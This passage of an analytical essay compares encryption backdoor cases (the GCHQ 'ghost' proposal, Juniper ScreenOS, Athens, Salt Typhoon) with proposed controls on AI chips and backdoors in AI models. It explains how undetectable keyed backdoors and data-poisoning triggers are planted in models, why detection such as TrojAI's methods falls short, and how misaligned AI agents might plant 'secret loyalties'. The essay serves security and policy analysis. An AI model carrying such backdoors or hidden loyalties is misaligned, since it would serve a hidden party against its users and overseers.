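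Levy and Robinson also proposed that a messaging company leave its encryption alone and "silently add a law enforcement participant to a group chat or call" (quoted in MacRumors, 2019). They considered this no more intrusive than an ordinary wiretap. In an encrypted group chat, each device encrypts messages for every member, and it usually gets the list of members and their public keys from the company's servers. Under the proposal, the servers would add one more key, and the app would not notify users of the extra member. Critics called this the "ghost" proposal.

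Levy and Robinson's plan involves no escrow key, so an intruder has no constant like Q to replace. A response in Lawfare credited them with breaking new ground. EFF, the American digital rights group, agreed that the plan avoided key escrow but still called it a mandated backdoor. In *Evaluating the GCHQ Exceptional Access Proposal*, Schneier (2019) wrote that nearly all computer security technologists think eavesdropping features make systems fundamentally less secure.

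The *Coalition Letter to GCHQ on Ghost Proposal* (2019) was the most specific reply. It argued that the plan would undermine authentication, which lets users know whom they are talking to, and would violate Levy and Robinson's own principles on trust and transparency. The authentication point is the closest to the Juniper argument. If an app hides a participant on the server's command, an intruder who controls the server can add a hidden participant too. However, the intruder would have to interfere with each conversation and might leave traces on the company's systems, which is riskier than copying traffic from a firewall whose Q the intruder has already replaced.

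Openness would also make key substitution easier to catch in an escrow scheme. The authorities could publish their public key, and anyone able to inspect the product could check that it contained that key. The holder of the secret key could try to decrypt test traffic from every new release, and a failure would expose a changed key. Nobody is known to have made either check on ScreenOS. Juniper said in 2013 that it used its own points but did not give their values. It could have found the new Q by comparing the constant in its releases with a trusted record.

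With these checks, a proposer could meet part of the burden of proof. However, the checks would not prevent theft of the secret key, and an intruder might avoid them by sending the altered software only to chosen customers.

### Athens and Salt Typhoon

In two other well-known cases, intruders got into telephone companies' systems for lawful wiretapping. Between August 2004 and March 2005, unknown intruders listened to the mobile phones of about 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* (2007) that the intruders had installed software in Vodafone Greece's Ericsson-made telephone exchanges that used the wiretapping functions already there. Vodafone had not bought the companion product that normally controls and logs such taps. This was misuse of existing access, because the intruders altered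 the exchanges' software but did not replace anyone's key.

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. In 2024 US officials said the hackers had broken into several American telephone companies, taken call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics. They had also copied information about court-ordered surveillance. Press reports said they had reached the companies' systems for carrying out wiretap orders. This too was misuse of existing access, and no public account mentions a replaced key. It is less clear whether the hackers intercepted calls through the wiretap systems or some other way.

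Both cases support the broader claim that access built for the authorities attracts intruders. Athens is the better evidence because the intruders definitely used the built-in wiretapping functions. ScreenOS is the only one of the three in which an intruder is known to have replaced a key.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union in late 2026

The British government wants Apple to keep the ability to read data that customers store in iCloud. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature removes that ability by keeping the encryption keys only on users' devices. The government served Apple with a technical capability notice, a secret order that compels a company to make its services accessible to investigators, and Apple withdrew the feature for British users in February 2025. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reported the end of Apple's first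 legal challenge. In August 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the government had limited its demand to UK users and that Apple was challenging it again.

On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that the British government had served Apple with a secret encryption notice (*Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*, 2026). The government had refused to confirm or deny the notice's existence for almost two years. The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and they will hear that question in the first half of 2027 (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The government says that it never has direct access to a company's systems and that the notice only requires Apple to remain able to help with lawful requests.

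If Apple keeps the keys, the main dangers are that someone steals or misuses them, so Athens is a closer comparison than ScreenOS. The terms of the notice are still secret, so outside experts cannot examine the arrangement. That secrecy is hard to reconcile with the transparency that Levy and Robinson promised.

The European Commission has asked an expert group to help it find technical ways for police to read encrypted data "while safeguarding cybersecurity and fundamental rights". Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access* reported that the resulting "technology roadmap" was due in the second quarter of 2026, and that the Commission had not said it would propose a law requiring companies to break encryption. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, passed on a colleague's description of the roadmap as a plan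 for "a square that is also round". The Commission was still preparing the roadmap on 12 June, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Encryption and concerns about access to private online communication* (2026).

The agency's paper includes a survey of 26,453 people across the EU. When asked who might read their private messages without permission, 62% were worried about criminals, 49% about foreign governments and 37% about law enforcement. Key substitution matters because it can transfer access from the police to the criminals and foreign governments that more people worry about. The Commission will have to explain how any method it recommends would prevent that.

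EU negotiators are also working on a child sexual abuse regulation that critics call Chat Control. The Commission's 2022 proposal included scanning encrypted messages, but by late November 2026 the negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content (*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*, 2026). Temporary rules allow companies to scan other messages voluntarily, and in July the EU extended those rules until 2028 (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) reported on 2 December that important points remained unsettled, although the talks were supposed to finish on 8 December.

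By 1 December, 594 researchers had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026). They think the latest text leaves room for client-side scanning, in which software on a user's device inspects messages before encrypting them. They object mainly that scanners would wrongly flag large numbers of innocent people and that governments could use them to look for political content. Neither their letter nor Martin's account of the British ruling mentions Juniper.

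The comparison would be fair for client-side scanning. Many scanners compare images with a list of digital fingerprints, and users cannot tell from a fingerprint what picture it matches. Someone who replaced the list could make phones search for different pictures without changing the program, although they would also need a way to receive the results.

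## The argument applied to AI chips and AI models, 2022 to 2026

People who argue about built-in controls on AI chips tend to cite the Clipper chip rather than Juniper. Nvidia's August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, presents Clipper as an example of everything wrong with built-in backdoors. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also uses Clipper to argue against a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists the comparison with Clipper among seven myths about the bill. None of the three mentions Juniper or Dual EC. In research on AI models, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) cites Dual EC as background.

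Clipper is a poor example of an outsider taking over a backdoor. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way for users to keep Clipper's encryption while stopping the government from recovering their keys. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law wrongly describes his finding as a flaw that allowed unauthorised access through the chip's backdoor. Juniper is a better precedent for what Nvidia fears, because an intruder there took over a built-in mechanism by substituting a key. Whether that precedent applies to AI depends on what each mechanism can do and how it authenticates the people who control it.

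### Location checks, licences and shutdown

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. The proposed remedies differ greatly in how much power they give someone other than the buyer over a chip after its sale.

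A location check gives an attacker the least to repurpose. In the version the Action Fund describes, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply, which locates the chip to within about 50 miles. A signal travels at most 186 miles in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be no more than 93 miles away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. The chip must also sign its reply with its own secret key, or another computer near the server could answer for it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law calls such timing methods complex and often unreliable. It also points out that a server in Singapore might belong to Google or to a Chinese shell company, and better timing would not show which.

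Licences that expire are a stronger control. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law summarizes a January 2024 report in which the research organisation RAND proposed "offline licensing", where each licence would let a chip do a certain amount of processing before the owner had to renew it. RAND also suggested limiting how many other chips, or which types, a chip could communicate with. This would matter because developers train large models on many chips working together. The same month, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed similar controls and also proposed having users report processing data to manufacturers.

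Remote shutdown would let someone stop a chip by sending it a command. Nvidia compared this to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The company argued that a hardwired kill switch would be a permanent flaw beyond the owner's control and a single point of failure for the hospitals, air-traffic systems and data centres that use its chips. It did not object to optional software that the user controls.

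Someone who takes over one of these mechanisms gains only the powers that its designers gave it. With a location check, they could find out where chips are or let smugglers hide them. With a shutdown command, they could stop a data centre at once. They could also stop chips by refusing to renew expiring licences, but this would take longer.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether someone had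 illegally diverted a chip.

The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman explains that Commerce would choose among about four options, including timing signals. Companies would have to tell the department's Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden destinations, or when they had evidence of tampering. Rehman complains that smugglers could prepare for "periodic" audits because these need not be surprise visits, but audits have no cryptographic key for an intruder to replace.

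The Action Fund claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", so manufacturers could still add a kill switch voluntarily. It is less clear whether Commerce could require one later. The March text also orders a study of "enhanced" mechanisms, due two years after enactment, and gives the department up to two more years to require any it considers appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law found a stronger hint of such a requirement in the original Senate version, which would have required officials to study ways "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Opponents are right that the bill could lead to more than location checks, though it does not order anything more.

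The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before each chip could connect.

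Nvidia's actions have since made the claim of infeasibility harder to defend. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced an expansion of its export compliance programmes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia's chips must now use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where each chip is. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and its records are used in government audits. It determines location partly from signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In 2025 Nvidia had made it a condition that such features be optional, but the software is now mandatory for these customers.

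The bill is close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that senators were set to add it and two other export-control bills, and that the Chinese embassy objected. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the measures on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes his approval as the last one the package needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December it had not released this year's final text, which may differ from the March version.

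### An illustration: the wrong key in a chip

In an invented example, a company sells chips that work only with a valid licence, a small file giving the chip's serial number, the amount of computing allowed and an expiry date. The company signs each licence with a secret key. The chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs it, checks the signature with the matching public key it contains, so nobody can forge a licence without the secret key.

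1. An intruder gets into the server where the company prepares its firmware and replaces the public key with another, for which the intruder has the secret.
2. The company, unaware of the change, approves the firmware and sends it to customers.
3. Updated chips now reject the company's licences and accept the intruder's.

The intruder can license smuggled chips indefinitely, and honest customers' chips stop working when their current licences expire. The intruder could also write a kill switch from scratch, but taking over the company's requires changing only one number.

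This substitution would be much easier to notice than the one at Juniper. As far as anyone knows, nobody at Juniper ever used a secret matching the company's Q, so nothing stopped working when Q changed. The chip company uses its secret every day, so licence renewals would start to fail. If licences last 90 days, a chip renewed just before the update might not show the problem for 90 days, but with thousands of customers, somebody would probably run into it within hours. Even a few hours of confusion could be useful to a saboteur in a crisis.

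A smuggler would want the change to last, and could add a second key instead of replacing the first. The chips would then accept licences from both the company and the intruder. Nothing would break, so nobody would have an obvious reason to investigate, but the intruder could not stop honest customers' chips. An intruder would therefore find it hard to get both secrecy and the power to shut chips down in this design.

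The company could test each firmware release with a genuine licence before shipping it, which would catch a replaced key but not an added one. It could also have a second team build the firmware on separate machines and compare the two builds byte for byte. That would catch either change, unless the intruder had altered the source code that both teams used.

The strongest protection is to fix both the key and the circuit that does the checking in the chip's hardware, because an intruder can make firmware skip the check. But then the company cannot change the key either. If the key's secret leaks, forged licences will work on every chip the company has sold, for as long as those chips last. A common compromise is to fix only a master key in hardware, keep its secret offline and use it to approve working keys. The company can then replace a working key that leaks, but it still can't replace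 the master key.

### Backdoors in models that answer to a secret key

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an AI model can contain a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key can use and that no practical amount of testing will reveal.

Their example is a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on applications it has set aside. But the firm has kept a key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, for instance to the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could sell this as a service to rejected applicants.

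Goldwasser and colleagues use a digital signature scheme to build the backdoor into any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The altered model gives a different answer when the fine detail of an input carries a valid signature. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so a tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from an unaltered one. Someone who has seen several doctored inputs still can't make a new one. The proof covers only testers who feed the model inputs and look at its answers, so an expert who examined its inner workings might find the backdoor.

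"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022) proves that for two simple kinds of model, even a full inspection would not reveal a backdoor. Training starts from random numbers. A dishonest trainer can pick numbers that look random but fit a secret, then follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data. An inspector who has the finished model, the training data and the starting numbers still cannot efficiently distinguish the model from one trained honestly. This closely resembles the problem with Q in Dual EC. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, as most cryptography does, and they do not extend to large language models, the kind behind chatbots.

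The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the firm had used them properly, a remedy similar to Certicom's idea of deriving Q from published text. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes much more work than the training, and that the method is much harder to apply when the client depends on the firm's expertise as well as its computers. Retraining the model a little does not reliably help, because the signature-based backdoor can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can help, but only if the defender knows roughly how much an attacker will alter the input.

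### Detection and secret loyalties

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, spent several years working on the practical problem of backdoors in AI models through a programme called TrojAI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways of finding a backdoor in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It is quick, but works much less well on large, complex models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It did better as models grew, but needs far more computing power.

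Neither method is enough for large language models. Reese and colleagues call these models a "security crisis", because an attacker can hide a trigger in an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, and there are too many possible inputs to search. They also found that models can develop "natural" trojans, for example by learning to associate cows with grass, so an investigator who finds a trigger cannot be sure that anyone planted it. No one can yet remove a known backdoor and be certain that nothing is left. The programme's testers planted the backdoors that its detectors had to find, so a determined adversary might well evade detection more often than these results suggest.

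In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider a worse possibility, a "secret loyalty", in which a model works for somebody's interests across many situations without waiting for a trigger. They think those who might plant one include states, insiders, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents. The developer could also do it, as the dishonest firm does in the loan example. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models were not yet capable of such scheming but might be soon. Models have improved quickly since then, so that judgment may already be out of date.

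Banerjee and Aarne regard simpler backdoors with trigger phrases as feasible now. They cite research from the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. An outsider who plants such documents on the public internet may not need to break into the developer's systems. Banerjee and Aarne recommend securing those systems, auditing training data, examining finished models and monitoring them in use, but they consider all four defences seriously underdeveloped.

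Most of this work is about someone planting a new backdoor, whereas the Juniper argument is about someone taking over an existing one. The argument therefore applies to models only if a developer or government has already built in secret access.

### How closely the cases match ScreenOS

The table covers the same questions for each mechanism. For models, it separates backdoors with a secret key from those that respond to a trigger phrase learned in training.

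| Mechanism | What plays the part of Q | Who can change it | Would a change show? | Who is locked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenOS | The constant Q | Anyone who can alter the firmware | Not in use or in ordinary tests | Anyone who held the old secret |
| Licensed chip | The key that checks licences | Anyone who can alter the firmware, but nobody if hardware holds the key | Yes, at the next renewal | The chip's maker |
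| Location check | The key by which the chip recognises the checking server | Anyone who can alter the software | Yes, genuine checks fail | Whoever runs the checks |
| Model with a keyed backdoor | The public key hidden in the model | Anyone who can find and alter it | Not in ordinary tests | The holder of the old key |
| Model with a trigger phrase | Nothing exact | Someone who can retrain the model | Perhaps, if retraining changes other behaviour | Possibly nobody |

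The keyed backdoor looks like the closest match, but it is harder for an outsider to take over. Q was visible in ScreenOS, and anyone who knew the 2007 attack could see what replacing it would do. In the models where Goldwasser and colleagues proved that inspection fails, an outside intruder cannot tell whether there is a backdoor, let alone find the part to change. The secret also depends on the numbers training started from, so replacing it would probably mean retraining the model. An insider who knew about a signature-based backdoor could take it over more easily, since that need not involve retraining.

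A trigger phrase is more like the hard-coded password in ScreenOS. Anyone who learns the phrase can use it, so theft is a more obvious danger than substitution. An intruder who retrains the model to obey a new phrase adds a second backdoor and may leave the old one working.

A developer can detect changes to a finished model by comparing its file with a trusted fingerprint, much as Juniper could have compared constants. The comparison won't reveal tampering that took place before the developer recorded the fingerprint, such as an intruder poisoning the training data.

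Location checks, at least as the Action Fund describes them, are the weakest match. The software is public, the owner controls it, and it can neither read the chip's work nor stop it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law fears that attackers could use the mechanism to find chips in sensitive government systems or to disable them. Finding them is a fair concern wherever the software runs, although the March text covers chips abroad and American owners would not have to install it. Disabling them would take a further flaw or an added function, because a location check cannot turn a chip off. The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Foreign spies would want that record, but they could not get it by replacing a key and would have to steal it.
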